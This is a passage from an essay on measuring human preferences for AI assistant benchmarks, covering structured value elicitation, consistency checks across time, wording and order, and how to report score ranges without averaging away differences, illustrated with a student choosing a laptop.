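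Gregory and colleagues give an example of why a survey's purpose matters. People may value a damaged habitat more if a company they detest spilled the chemicals. A survey used to predict a public vote should include this reaction, because it will affect the vote. A survey for a court should exclude it if the law treats blame as irrelevant to the habitat's value. Likewise, a benchmark for predicting what students will buy should copy the conditions of a real shop, while one for judging which laptop would serve a student well should be designed to remove the effects of the shop's sales tactics.

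Gregory and colleagues had already proposed a detailed procedure for pricing environmental damage. Surveys usually asked people for a single sum that they would pay, and the procedure breaks that question into pieces. Applied to the student, it has four steps:

1. **List what matters.** She and other students name the features they care about, and someone who knows laptops supplies the facts. She doesn't need to understand battery chemistry to say that she wants to get through a day of lectures.
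2. **Score and weigh.** She scores each feature over a fixed span, such as 1.0 to 2.0 kg, and then says how much the whole span matters compared with the others. A weight on lightness means little without the span, because a difference of 50 grams hardly matters to anyone.
3. **Add up.** A formula combines the scores and weights into a total for each laptop.
4. **Vary the inputs.** The interviewer changes the scores and weights to see which changes alter the result, then returns to those questions.

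The second step includes consistency checks. If she says that the span of weights matters twice as much as the span of battery life, and that battery life matters four times as much as screen size, the interviewer checks whether she thinks weight matters eight times as much as screen size. If she says three times, at least one of her answers has to change, but the check doesn't show which one is wrong.

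This method requires an analyst to guide every group through the whole procedure, so Gregory and colleagues planned to consult fewer than 100 people where an ordinary survey might ask hundreds or thousands. They expected some people to find it repugnant to put numbers on their values. They accepted that the method would affect people's values, as every method does, but argued that it would at least leave a record others could inspect.

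There is little evidence that the building code works. *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* describes an attempt to apply it with two managers of oyster habitats. The managers practised the judgments with values the researchers supplied, then made them for a familiar decision, and finally for the real one. Their weights seemed free of the prominence effect, the tendency to give the most important feature more weight when choosing than when matching. A study of two people can show that the procedure is feasible, but not that it generally removes the effect.

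An interview like this takes too much effort for buying an $850 laptop. It makes more sense for building a small, careful set of test cases, or for requests with large consequences, such as choosing a medical treatment. Even then, the interview may give the student weights she didn't have before, so a benchmark that uses them would score assistants against preferences the interviewer helped to create. Having two interviewers work separately with similar students would show how much the interviewer affects the weights.

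### Asking again and asking differently

Checking whether an answer holds up takes much less work than constructing one carefully. Ghafouri and colleagues describe several checks, each needing a different kind of data.

| Check | What the judge does | What a failure suggests | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Asks the same question weeks later | No real opinion, or carelessness | People may remember their answer or have changed their mind for good reasons |
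| Wording | Describes the same thing in different words | A constructed preference | Someone has to decide that the wordings are equivalent |
| Order | Changes which option comes first | The person is settling for an early option | It needs many people, or repeated questions to the same people |
| Related items | Asks several questions about the same value | The person has no consistent position | Someone has to decide which questions belong together |

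Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing consistent raters to find those who understand "helpful" differently. Interviews take more time than adding questions to a form.

A judge can also vary the procedure between people. In *Assigning value to preparation for prostate cancer decision making*, researchers asked patients by telephone how much they would pay for a decision aid, randomly starting the bidding at $10 or $200 so they could measure the starting number's effect and allow for it. Similarly, if graders are comparing laptops, half could see weight first and the other half battery life.

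To learn about individuals, researchers must ask the same person in several ways. In the experiment in *Context matters*, for example, every participant completed four tasks that measure attitudes to risk. Asking repeatedly takes longer, and people may keep their later answers consistent with their earlier ones.

Answers should also change when the thing being rated changes in a way that matters. A rater who gives every reply 70 out of 100 passes all the checks for consistency across time, wording and order. Gregory and colleagues cite a survey in which people in Toronto said they would pay almost as much to protect fishing in a small part of Ontario as in all of the province's lakes. Their answers were steady but barely depended on the number of lakes protected. Ghafouri and colleagues tested for this problem with pairs of requests, one clearly more harmful than the other. In 7.9% of 392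 comparisons, people rated the less harmful request at least 15 points higher.

Raters should be able to say that they have no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues note that survey results can shift dramatically when people are allowed to answer "I don't know". They also found that traits such as demographics and ideology explained almost none of the differences in raters' consistency, so a developer can't easily select reliable raters in advance and has to repeat some questions to check consistency.

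Testing three wordings in two orders on two dates takes 12 ratings per item instead of one, or 12,000 for a benchmark with 1,000 items. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest checking a small subset. Repeating the ratings for only 50 items would bring the total down to 1,550. But if 10 of the 50 verdicts changed with the wording, the true share for the whole benchmark could plausibly be between about 9% and 31%. A check of this size is enough to detect a serious problem, but not to correct individual scores.

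### Reporting how far a score moves

The developer then has to report the results without averaging the differences away. Suppose graders compare the laptops that two assistants, X and Y, recommended in 100 conversations. These figures are invented:

| How graders compared the laptops | Preferred X's laptop | Preferred Y's laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing, with weight listed first | 58 | 42 |
| Choosing, with battery life listed first | 47 | 53 |
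| Naming a price for each laptop | 44 | 56 |

X's share ranges from 44 to 58, so the winner depends on how the developer asks. The average is almost a tie, at 49.7 for X, and a reader who sees only that might think the laptops are about equally good by any measure.

The developer should report the explicit constraints separately. If X exceeded the spending limit in 2 conversations and Y did so in 9, those counts stay the same however graders compare the laptops. X is better at keeping to the limit, but neither assistant has shown that it handles the trade-off better. A single combined score would hide this, because a change in the order of the features could cancel out Y's mistakes about price.

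The reported range depends on which versions of the question the developer includes. A developer could hide a loss by adding a leading question that favours its own assistant and then pointing to the wide range, or claim a win by leaving out every version it expects to lose. Fixing the versions in advance, and including only those a fair questioner might use, limits both manipulations. A public ranking also needs a rule for overlapping results, such as listing two assistants as tied unless one wins under every version.
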